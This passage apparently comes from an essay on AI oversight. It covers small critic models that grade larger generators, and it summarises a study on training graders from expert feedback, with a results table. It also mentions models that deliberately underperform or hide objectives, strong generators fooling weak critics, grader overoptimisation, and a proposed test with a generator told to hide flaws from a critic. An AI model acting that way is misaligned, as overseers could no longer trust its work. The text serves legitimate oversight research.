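A larger main model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't assess its own work independently, as a separately trained critic might. If the critic has one narrow job, people can test it more thoroughly than they could test a general model on everything it does. A small model is also probably less able to deceive people deliberately, which makes it a more plausible starting point for the chain of trusted assistants in Krueger's argument. But a weak critic is also easier for a strong generator to fool.

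A separate critic could also apply a few experts' judgement to far more answers than the experts could read. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this on two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories in one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research in the other. For each task, a copy of the same model graded the output, and a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert.

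The researchers trained the generator on the grader's scores. When the grader followed written instructions, they stopped training once the expert's opinion of the results began to fall, collected new written feedback from the expert, and updated the instructions. When they fine-tuned the grader instead, they updated it at fixed intervals. They measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

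| Grader | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8% | 39% |
| Given instructions based on the expert's feedback | Up to 35%, with a fiftieth of the expert judgements | About 35%, with a thirtieth |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's feedback | About 80%, with as little as a twentieth; 100%, with a third | 100%, with a tenth |

Training directly on the expert's scores raised the quality of the stories by 39 points out of 100. Training with the untrained grader raised it by about 3 points, and training with the fine-tuned grader raised it by about 31 while using far fewer expert judgements than direct training. Graders that learned only from the expert's scores, without written explanations, were much easier to overoptimise.

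These results are good evidence that a modest model can learn to apply an expert's standards, but weaker evidence for small critics, because each grader was the same size as the generator it graded. No people took part, so it is unclear whether real experts would write feedback as consistent or as easy to learn from. The stories and plans improved, but this did not improve anyone's understanding of the models that wrote them.

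Some researchers want to train models for that understanding directly. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets out a plan for models that answer questions about other models, such as when a model deliberately underperforms or whether it has an objective it would deny if asked. Steinhardt (2026), in *Oversight Foundation Models*, says such assistants should report in terms people can act on. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes agents that search for situations in which a model fails, and a tool called Docent that turns a vague description of a behaviour into specific criteria.

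These assistants come closer than a code critic to what oversight needs, because their output is information for people. They are specialised but not necessarily small. Schwettmann describes training them on vast amounts of safety-relevant data, and Transluce hopes its training objective will be as general for oversight as predicting the next word has been for capabilities. They are quite different from the cheap critic a company might want for improving its product.

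To test fairly how much a small critic helps oversight, researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same unrevised answers, one with comments from the small critic and the other with comments from the main model. They would then count the faulty answers each group approved when the comments were right, when they were wrong, and when the critic reported nothing. Some of the answers should come from a generator instructed to hide a flaw from the critic, since a critic that catches accidental mistakes may miss deliberate ones.
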